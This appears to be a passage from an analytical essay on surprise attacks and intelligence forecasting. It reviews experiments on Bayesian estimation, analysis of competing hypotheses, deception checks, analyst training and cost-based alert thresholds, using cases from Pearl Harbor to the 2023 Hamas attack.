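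Jervis admits in his introduction to the roundtable that he studied only cases with the same outcome, after teaching students not to. Suppose 80% of all intelligence staffs hold a confident belief about the enemy, whether or not it misleads them. A historian who examines four surprises then has a 41% chance of finding such a belief in all four, even if it contributed to none of them. To show that the belief matters, the historian also needs to know how often staffs who were not surprised held one.

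The CIA has a record of one war scare that ended in peace. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports the probabilities that six senior analysts gave on 30 August. Five put the chance of an attack between 20% and 40%, and the sixth, Analyst B, put it at 85%. Analyst B also gave no weight to the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing in September, which another analyst took as a strong sign of peace. The Soviet Union did not attack, and Analyst B's estimate is now little known. If it had attacked, histories would present Analyst B, like Clubb and Siman-Tov, as the expert whom colleagues should have believed. Almost every crisis has someone who predicts the worst, so finding a neglected dissenter after a disaster shows little by itself about how a staff treats dissent.

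Bar-Joseph and McDermott tried to repair the method by comparing pairs of cases from the same war. Stalin ignored the warnings of June 1941, but by October he had accepted reports that Japan would not attack Siberia, and he moved troops from there to defend Moscow. Israel missed the attack of 6 October 1973, but six days later the Mossad warned of a new Egyptian offensive, and Israel waited to meet it. The Americans failed to anticipate both the North Korean invasion in June 1950 and the Chinese one that autumn. Bar-Joseph and McDermott argue from these pairs that recovery from a surprise depends on the leader, and that leaders who crave certainty or cannot bear criticism fail to learn from it.

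The pairs weaken the explanation that the ordinary limits of human judgement are enough to cause a surprise, because the same people did much better within days or months. The reviewers in the roundtable were less convinced by the explanation that replaces it. Dahl pointed out that the evidence that Stalin learned is largely that he rejected warnings the first time and accepted them the second. Friedman noted that MacArthur had little to do with the failure of June 1950, so he had no mistake of his own to learn from. Joshua Rovner thought the theory needed a new psychological factor whenever Stalin behaved unexpectedly. And all the successes came after the fighting had started, when, as at Midway, nobody needed persuading that the enemy would attack.

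Dahl also studied attacks that officials prevented, and his two conditions for success, precise intelligence and a leader willing to act on it, fit the cases here fairly well. Washington had both in 2022. Stalin had fairly precise intelligence and refused to use it. In 2023 Israel had precise intelligence about the attack plan but not its date, and that intelligence didn't reach the officer who could have acted on it. There are only a few cases here, and willingness to act is easier to recognise once the outcome is known.

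Both successful and failed warnings involved confident beliefs and dissenters. The successes differed mainly in having better evidence of the enemy's decision, and in that evidence reaching someone who weighed it against the prevailing belief. The evidence before Pearl Harbor was weaker than before the other surprises. The Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973 and 2023 had evidence that identified the attack, and the Americans in Korea had already fought the Chinese divisions.

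| Case | Prevailing belief | Strongest contrary signals | How officials explained them | What happened to dissent | Would better updating have changed the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1941 | Japan would strike south while its large carriers stayed home | Tokyo's request for berths; missing carriers | Thorough consuls; ships in port | Open disagreement about carriers, none about Hawaii | Somewhat: Oahu more likely, but still behind Manila |
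| Soviet Union, 1941 | Hitler would settle with Britain first and issue an ultimatum | Massed troops; agents' reports of the date | British provocation; German pressure | Punished, or altered before it reached Stalin | Very likely |
| Korea, 1950 | China would not risk a world war, or air power would stop it | Zhou's warning; Chinese prisoners; the October attack | Bluff; replacements; defence of the border | Clubb argued from outside the military chain | Yes on intervention, less on Chinese fighting power |
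| Israel, 1973 | Egypt would wait until it could deal with Israel's air force | Massed armies; departure of Soviet families | An exercise; Syrian fear of Israel | A superior held back Siman-Tov's papers | Yes, by a day or more |
| Israel, 2023 | Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern | The attack plan; training for it; phone cards | Unrealistic; same as the year before | Senior intelligence officers received it and kept their forecast | Enough for an alert, not for a date |
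| Ukraine, 2022, in Washington and London | Russia meant to invade and would win quickly | Russian denials; a predicted date that passed | Deception; a change of timing | Allies disagreed openly | The forecast of invasion was right |
| Ukraine, 2022, in Paris and Berlin | Invasion would cost Russia too much | The build-up; American and British disclosures | Pressure for concessions | Allies' warnings met distrust left over from Iraq | Probably, with access to the sources |

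## What helps analysts and their organisations update better?

Since Pearl Harbor, governments have changed their warning procedures many times, usually without testing whether the new ones worked better. A few researchers have run tests, some on working analysts. An estimate can go wrong in four places, and a remedy for one error may leave the others uncorrected or make them worse.

| Where the error arises | Remedies |
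|---|---|
| Prior | Training in the use of base rates; devil's advocates |
| Likelihood | Analysis of competing hypotheses; training against confirmation bias; deception checks |
| Combination | Letting a formula do it; correcting and averaging estimates; frequent small revisions |
| Report and action | Written records of likelihoods; numerical estimates; responses prepared for ambiguous signals |

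### Combining the evidence: the CIA's trials

The CIA's replays of Korea and Cuba used evidence about crises that had already ended. In September 1969 the agency tried Bayes' rule on a crisis still under way, the scare over a possible Soviet attack on China. Fisk describes how the trial used the six senior analysts whose first estimates had ranged from 20% to 85%.

Each week the analysts gave a new probability of war by intuition and listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers combined the lists and merged duplicates so that nobody counted an event twice. Each analyst then estimated how likely it was that each event had really happened, and how likely the event would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. A version of Bayes' rule turned these figures into a second estimate.

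For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate stayed below the intuitive one all month. The exception was Analyst B, who started at 85% and whose calculated estimates were higher still. The Soviet Union did not attack, so for the other five the formula's estimates were closer to the outcome.

One peaceful month can't show which method is better, because the method that gives the lower estimate will look better whenever no attack comes. Suppose the true risk of an attack was 20%, and intuition gave 20% while the formula gave 10%. No attack would come in four out of five such crises, and the formula would look better each time. Over 100 such crises, intuition would have the better Brier score, but only slightly, at 0.16 against 0.17 (lower is better). Even a long record might not reveal so small a difference.

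The formula moved all six analysts further in the direction they already leaned. That may be an improvement, since people often change their estimates too little when they combine evidence. The shift may also come from analysts letting their opinions affect their likelihoods. For example, five events that are equally probable with or without an attack should not change anyone's estimate. But if an analyst who starts at 20% gives each event a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the formula correctly combines those figures and lowers the estimate to 8%. If another starts at 85% and gives each a ratio of 1.25, it raises the estimate to 95%.

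Fisk thought the trial's main benefit was the record it left. Before it began, analysts who disagreed would accuse each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no written record of what each had considered. Afterwards an official could see that two analysts differed over the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing, and by how much. Participants also valued the exchange, and one wrote that it exposed people to lines of analysis of which they were "dimly if at all aware".

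In the mid-1970s Schweitzer and his colleagues in the CIA's Office of Political Research turned this into a regular procedure. On the first day of each round, every analyst sent in whatever evidence seemed relevant. A coordinator circulated the combined list without saying who had contributed what. By the next day each analyst, working alone, had given likelihoods for each item. The coordinator then calculated a separate estimate for each analyst. The published report contained the evidence and a graph of the range of estimates.

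Schweitzer noticed that the analysts' lists overlapped surprisingly little, so collecting them brought together evidence that had been scattered among individuals. The Navy and Army failed to do this in 1941, when each office held evidence the others never saw. A similar procedure would have put Tokyo's request for ship positions next to Hypo's remarks on the missing carriers, if the officers responsible for secrecy had let the same people read both.

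The group tracked the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974, a year before South Vietnam collapsed, and of wars between the Soviet Union and China and between Israel and its neighbours. It correctly forecast that none of these would happen while it was watching. The calculated probabilities of war fell sooner than the analysts' intuitive estimates did, which is an advantage only if they would also rise sooner before a real attack. Schweitzer acknowledged that he could not judge this until one of the feared events occurred.

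He acknowledged other limits. Each report was at least three days old when readers received it, which is too slow for a crisis. A few analysts adjusted their likelihoods to get the answer they wanted. The group largely stopped this by removing names from the calculated graphs and giving analysts a separate chart for their hunches. The lists of events also left out things that had not happened, so the coordinator sometimes asked how likely it was that only the listed events would occur if an attack was coming. Officers trying to explain the carriers' radio silence in 1941 needed to ask the same question.

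### Judging each item: competing hypotheses

Schweitzer's analysts had to supply a likelihood for every item. Most agencies have preferred the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure without probabilities that Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. American and British government handbooks recommend it.

An analyst using the method lists all the reasonable hypotheses and all the significant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. The analyst marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and removes items that fit all the hypotheses equally well. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it becomes the provisional conclusion. The analyst then checks whether that conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports on all the hypotheses, and names future events that would count for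 or against the conclusion.

Working along the rows is good practice because the analyst has to ask how well each item of evidence fits each alternative. An officer who did this in December 1941 would have found that the carriers' radio silence was consistent with their being either in home port or in the open Pacific, and would have crossed it out because it didn't help decide between the two.

Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis is harder to defend. Suppose four reports are each three times as probable under hypothesis A as under B, and a fifth is twice as probable under B as under A. Together the five reports favour A by about 40 to 1. But if the analyst marks the fifth report "highly inconsistent" with A and just one report "inconsistent" with B, the method ranks B first.

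Controlled trials have not supported the claim in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". In the USS Iowa experiment by Cheikes and colleagues, filling in the method's matrix reduced confirmation bias only among participants who had never worked as analysts.

The most detailed trial is by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly chose 25 of 50 British intelligence analysts to get half a day's training in the method and instructions to use it. The other 25 worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, treating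 the characteristics as independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the third tribe, Conda, and an 8% chance of belonging to the smallest.

| What the analysts did | Using the method | Working as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how well items separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
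| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be checked |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts pay more attention to diagnostic evidence and less to the prior. Heuer's matrix has no place for base rates, and without them the smallest tribe in this problem looks about as likely as Conda, at roughly a third each. An attack on a given base in a given week is also rare, and some of the evidence always fits it, so a warning staff that used only the matrix would raise too many false alerts.

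After the task, the same analysts gave a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each characteristic had been. The ratings of those using the method were much closer to the characteristics' true value, with an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.17 for the other group. But knowing which evidence was useful did not help them combine it into better probabilities. Their probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, against 21 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

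The trial tested the method as analysts use it after ordinary training, which is also how an agency would get it. Its defenders can still object that few of the analysts followed it properly. Only five of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to, and only one applied the same scoring rule to every item. A better defence is that the scenario named all four tribes, so the trial could not show whether the method helps people think of hypotheses. The officers of 1941 who never listed Hawaii failed at that step, before the evidence came in.

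A separate experiment tested the version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The method made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias or gave some items too much weight because of their order. The groups were so small that the experiment would have missed a medium-sized effect more than half the time. But across the six published experiments, the method has had little or no overall benefit, and it may sometimes do harm.

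### Correcting and averaging the estimates

The tribe experiment also showed how much an office can gain by correcting analysts' figures afterwards. A man can belong to only one tribe, so an analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 100%. The average total was 154% for analysts who worked as they liked and 177% for those who used Heuer's method.

The researchers corrected this by finding the nearest set of figures that added up to 100%, which usually means taking the same amount off each. An analyst who gave 60%, 50%, 30% and 20%, a total of 160%, would get 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%. This cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures across the whole group cut it to 9. Most of that further gain came from averaging just two or three people, and giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more consistent did not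 help.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic. When the researchers applied the same correction to random numbers, the error fell from 33 points to 21. Averaging pulled the random figures towards 25% for every tribe, which is never very wrong in a problem with four possible answers. Averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes when the figures came from analysts, but not when they were random, so the analysts did know something that averaging brought out.

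Averaging was appropriate for the 50 analysts because they had all read the same facts. It would have been wrong for the three offices in the pooling example, because each had seen a different report.

An office can also use its own track record to correct its forecasts, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts who were too cautious. This is risky for attack warnings, because their correction turned 10% into zero, and a commander may need to act on a 10% chance of attack.

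Analysts can weigh only the evidence they find, and a language model may help them find more. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave 30 participants 50 news articles and a set of questions about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing and the rest were distractions. Half of the participants could use a tool that summarised the articles, answered questions based on them and highlighted names and places.

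Under time pressure, the participants with the tool gave better answers, and their estimates of how likely various statements were to be true were closer to experts' estimates. They were no more confident in their sources. The experiment does not show whether the tool improved their judgement or just saved them reading time, and the experts could themselves be wrong. The tool was much weaker than current language models, so newer tools might help more.

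### Allowing for deception

None of the remedies described so far would have protected the Americans from the false call signs that Japan broadcast in November 1941. The tribe experiment didn't test how analysts handle deception, because they knew that the prisoner had taken a truth serum. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) argues that Heuer's method can make analysts easier to deceive, because it leads them to ask how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence without asking how often that evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were false.

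Their example is krypton gas, which they describe as a by-product of enriching uranium. An agency that detects it may conclude that a country is building nuclear weapons, but engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose the agency initially puts the chance of an enrichment programme at 10%, and would detect krypton 90% of the time if there was one. If leak tests are rare, and the agency would detect krypton only 5% of the time without a programme, a detection raises the probability of a programme to 67%. If the country has many pipelines and the agency would detect krypton 60% of the time without a programme, the probability rises only to 14%. A government could also release krypton on purpose to frighten its neighbours.

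Stech and Elsässer added two steps to Heuer's method. Analysts must include deception among the hypotheses, and must estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. A computer program then calculates which observations would best distinguish the hypotheses. An enemy has to hide or fake these observations, so an agency should spend the most effort checking them.

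For the Japanese carriers, that would have meant looking for evidence that Japan could not produce with a radio set. Japan could easily fake a transmission with *Akagi*'s call sign. A sighting of the ship in harbour would have been harder to fake, but Japan kept foreigners out of its navy yards. An officer who had worked through these steps might have noticed that every sign that the carriers were at home was easy to fake.

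The paper also distinguishes a single faulty source from a coordinated deception. A broken sensor or a lying agent produces errors that don't match what other sources report, while a planned deception produces a consistent picture across many sources. The paper borrows a technique from R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence in wartime Britain: set up an experiment that forces the enemy to reveal something, as the false message about Midway's water supply did.

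Their evidence is an exercise in which they worked through what Japanese planners could have concluded before Midway. They did this knowing that the American carriers were waiting there, so the exercise shows that the method can be applied to such a case, but not that analysts would detect a deception with it.

Checks for deception can also make analysts reject genuine evidence. In a recent experiment, 32 intelligence analysts judged whether images were real or made by AI, and were right 72% of the time. A short training course raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, which the analysts had too often judged to be fake.

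### Training people to use priors and alternatives

A fairly simple remedy for the neglect of base rates in the tribe experiment is to turn percentages into counts and draw them as a branching tree. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught this method to 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school.

To use the technique for attack warning, an analyst might imagine 1,000 crises, of which 10 end in an attack. If a sign appears before 80% of attacks and in 9.6% of other crises, it appears in 8 of the 10 and in about 95 of the 990. Of the 103 crises with the sign, 8 end in an attack, so the probability of an attack when the sign appears is about 8%. When physicians were given the same figures as percentages in a problem about breast cancer, most gave answers around ten times too high.

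The trainees solved eight problems before the lesson and eight afterwards. In each problem they estimated the chance that a stranger belonged to group A and the chance that he belonged to group B, then chose one group. The share who consistently gave two chances that added up to 100% rose from 54% before the lesson to 83% afterwards. The share who at least once chose the group they had just rated less likely fell from nearly half to 17%.

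Mandel had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. He also tested the trainees straight after the lesson, though other experiments found that people taught with such diagrams kept the skill for at least five weeks, and in one case three months. The two groups in his problems were always the same size, so he did not test whether trainees would use a prior as low as that of an attack. The lesson would not help an analyst choose a prior, since it starts with the figure already given.

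Training against confirmation bias addresses the likelihoods instead. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested more than half of the experts who assess national risks for a European government, and 118 master's students. In a session of about 40 minutes, they heard an explanation of common biases and worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Afterwards, both groups were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis.

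The experts were less biased than the students before and after the training, even on questions outside their field. But after the session they still averaged at least 0.35 on a bias scale from 0 to 1. Participants' judgments of whether they were more or less biased than other people showed no relation to their measured bias, so an office can't rely on analysts to tell it who needs the training. As in Mandel's experiment, there was no untrained comparison group, and the test measured how people choose evidence, not whether their forecasts came true.

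A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing estimate. Israeli military intelligence set up a department for this after the 1973 war, and still had one in October 2023. The nearest tests, described by Dhami and colleagues, are of people who challenge their own views. People dismissed contrary evidence less when told to imagine how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way. Their probability estimates were also more accurate when the question named the alternative, for example by asking for the chance that the carriers were at sea rather than at home. That wording might also have helped Friedman's officials, who tended to believe whatever a question proposed.

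A devil's advocate appointed to argue for an attack would do so whether or not one was coming. His arguing for it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and under Bayes' rule it should not change his chief's estimate. His chief should ignore his conclusion and listen for any evidence or explanation that nobody had considered. An advocate in Turner's office could have asked why the Navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo but not Hawaii. That would have been more useful than a general warning against complacency.

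### Revising often and in small steps

American intelligence has also funded tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimate the probability of world events and researchers score their forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* reports four years of experiments by the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams. Less than an hour of training in probability, including how to look for base rates, improved volunteers' Brier scores, a measure of forecast accuracy, by 6% to 11%. The project's researchers also found that the most accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and by small amounts, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or kept their first answer.

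Frequent revision helps partly because the passage of time is evidence. Suppose an analyst estimates a 20% chance that a country will attack its neighbour within ten weeks, with the risk spread evenly across them. If five weeks pass without an attack, the chance of one before the deadline falls to about 11%. An analyst who waits for dramatic news before revising will still estimate 20%.

But this doesn't prove that revising often makes people accurate. People who check the news every day may simply care more or know more, and an office that ordered its analysts to revise daily might get more forecasts without any gain in accuracy. The experiments on single weak signals suggest that frequent revision could even do harm, because people overrate such signals. Small revisions also suit evidence that arrives gradually. When Hamas activated its phone cards or Opana's radar picked up a huge echo,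 a large revision was warranted.

### Reporting and acting on a small probability

A good estimate is of little use if the commander can't tell what it means. Stastny and Lehner compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet on events, and concluded that the market was more accurate. To score the reports, they relied on five analysts who had not written them to infer the probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed the conclusion. Whoever is right about the market, a score produced this way mixes the writers' errors with the readers' misunderstandings. A commander reading "attack possible" also has to guess the probability, which a numerical estimate would state.

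Wohlstetter thought better estimates could never be enough. At the end of her book on Pearl Harbor she wrote that no source would provide certainty, and that "our plans must work without it". She advised governments to expect ambiguous signals and to decide in advance on sensible responses to them, including to signals that might be false. They also had to be able to respond to repeated false alarms without starting a war.

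Under the cost-based alert rule, her advice is to find responses whose cost is low enough to justify them even when an attack is unlikely. A commander with only one kind of alert has one threshold and does nothing when the chance of an attack is below it. The table uses invented costs to show what three measures might have offered at Oahu. It sets the cost of a surprise attack at 1, and each measure is worth taking when the chance of an attack is greater than the measure's cost divided by the extra loss it prevents.

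| Measure | Cost | Extra loss prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff the radar and its information centre all day | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Keep fighters at 30 minutes' notice and ammunition beside the guns | 0.003 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Send the fleet to sea and search in every direction | 0.02 | 0.4 | 5% |

On Blum and Paté-Cornell's figures, there was a 2.5% chance on 6 December of an attack on Oahu within seven days. With these costs, a commander should have taken the two cheaper measures and kept the fleet in port. He would still have thought an attack unlikely, but Lockard's telephone call would have reached a working information centre, and fighters would have been ready to take off.

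Nobody has tested Wohlstetter's advice in an experiment, and the evidence from 1941 is mixed. Sending Hart's ships south from Manila in advance saved most of them, but keeping the Clark Field bombers in the air protected them only until they had to land to refuel.

Her condition about not starting a war is the hardest to meet, because the measures that best protect a force against surprise can look to the enemy like preparations to strike first. Staffing a radar centre would not alarm an enemy, but sending a fleet to sea might. Stalin feared provoking Hitler, and Stark feared triggering a Japanese attack.
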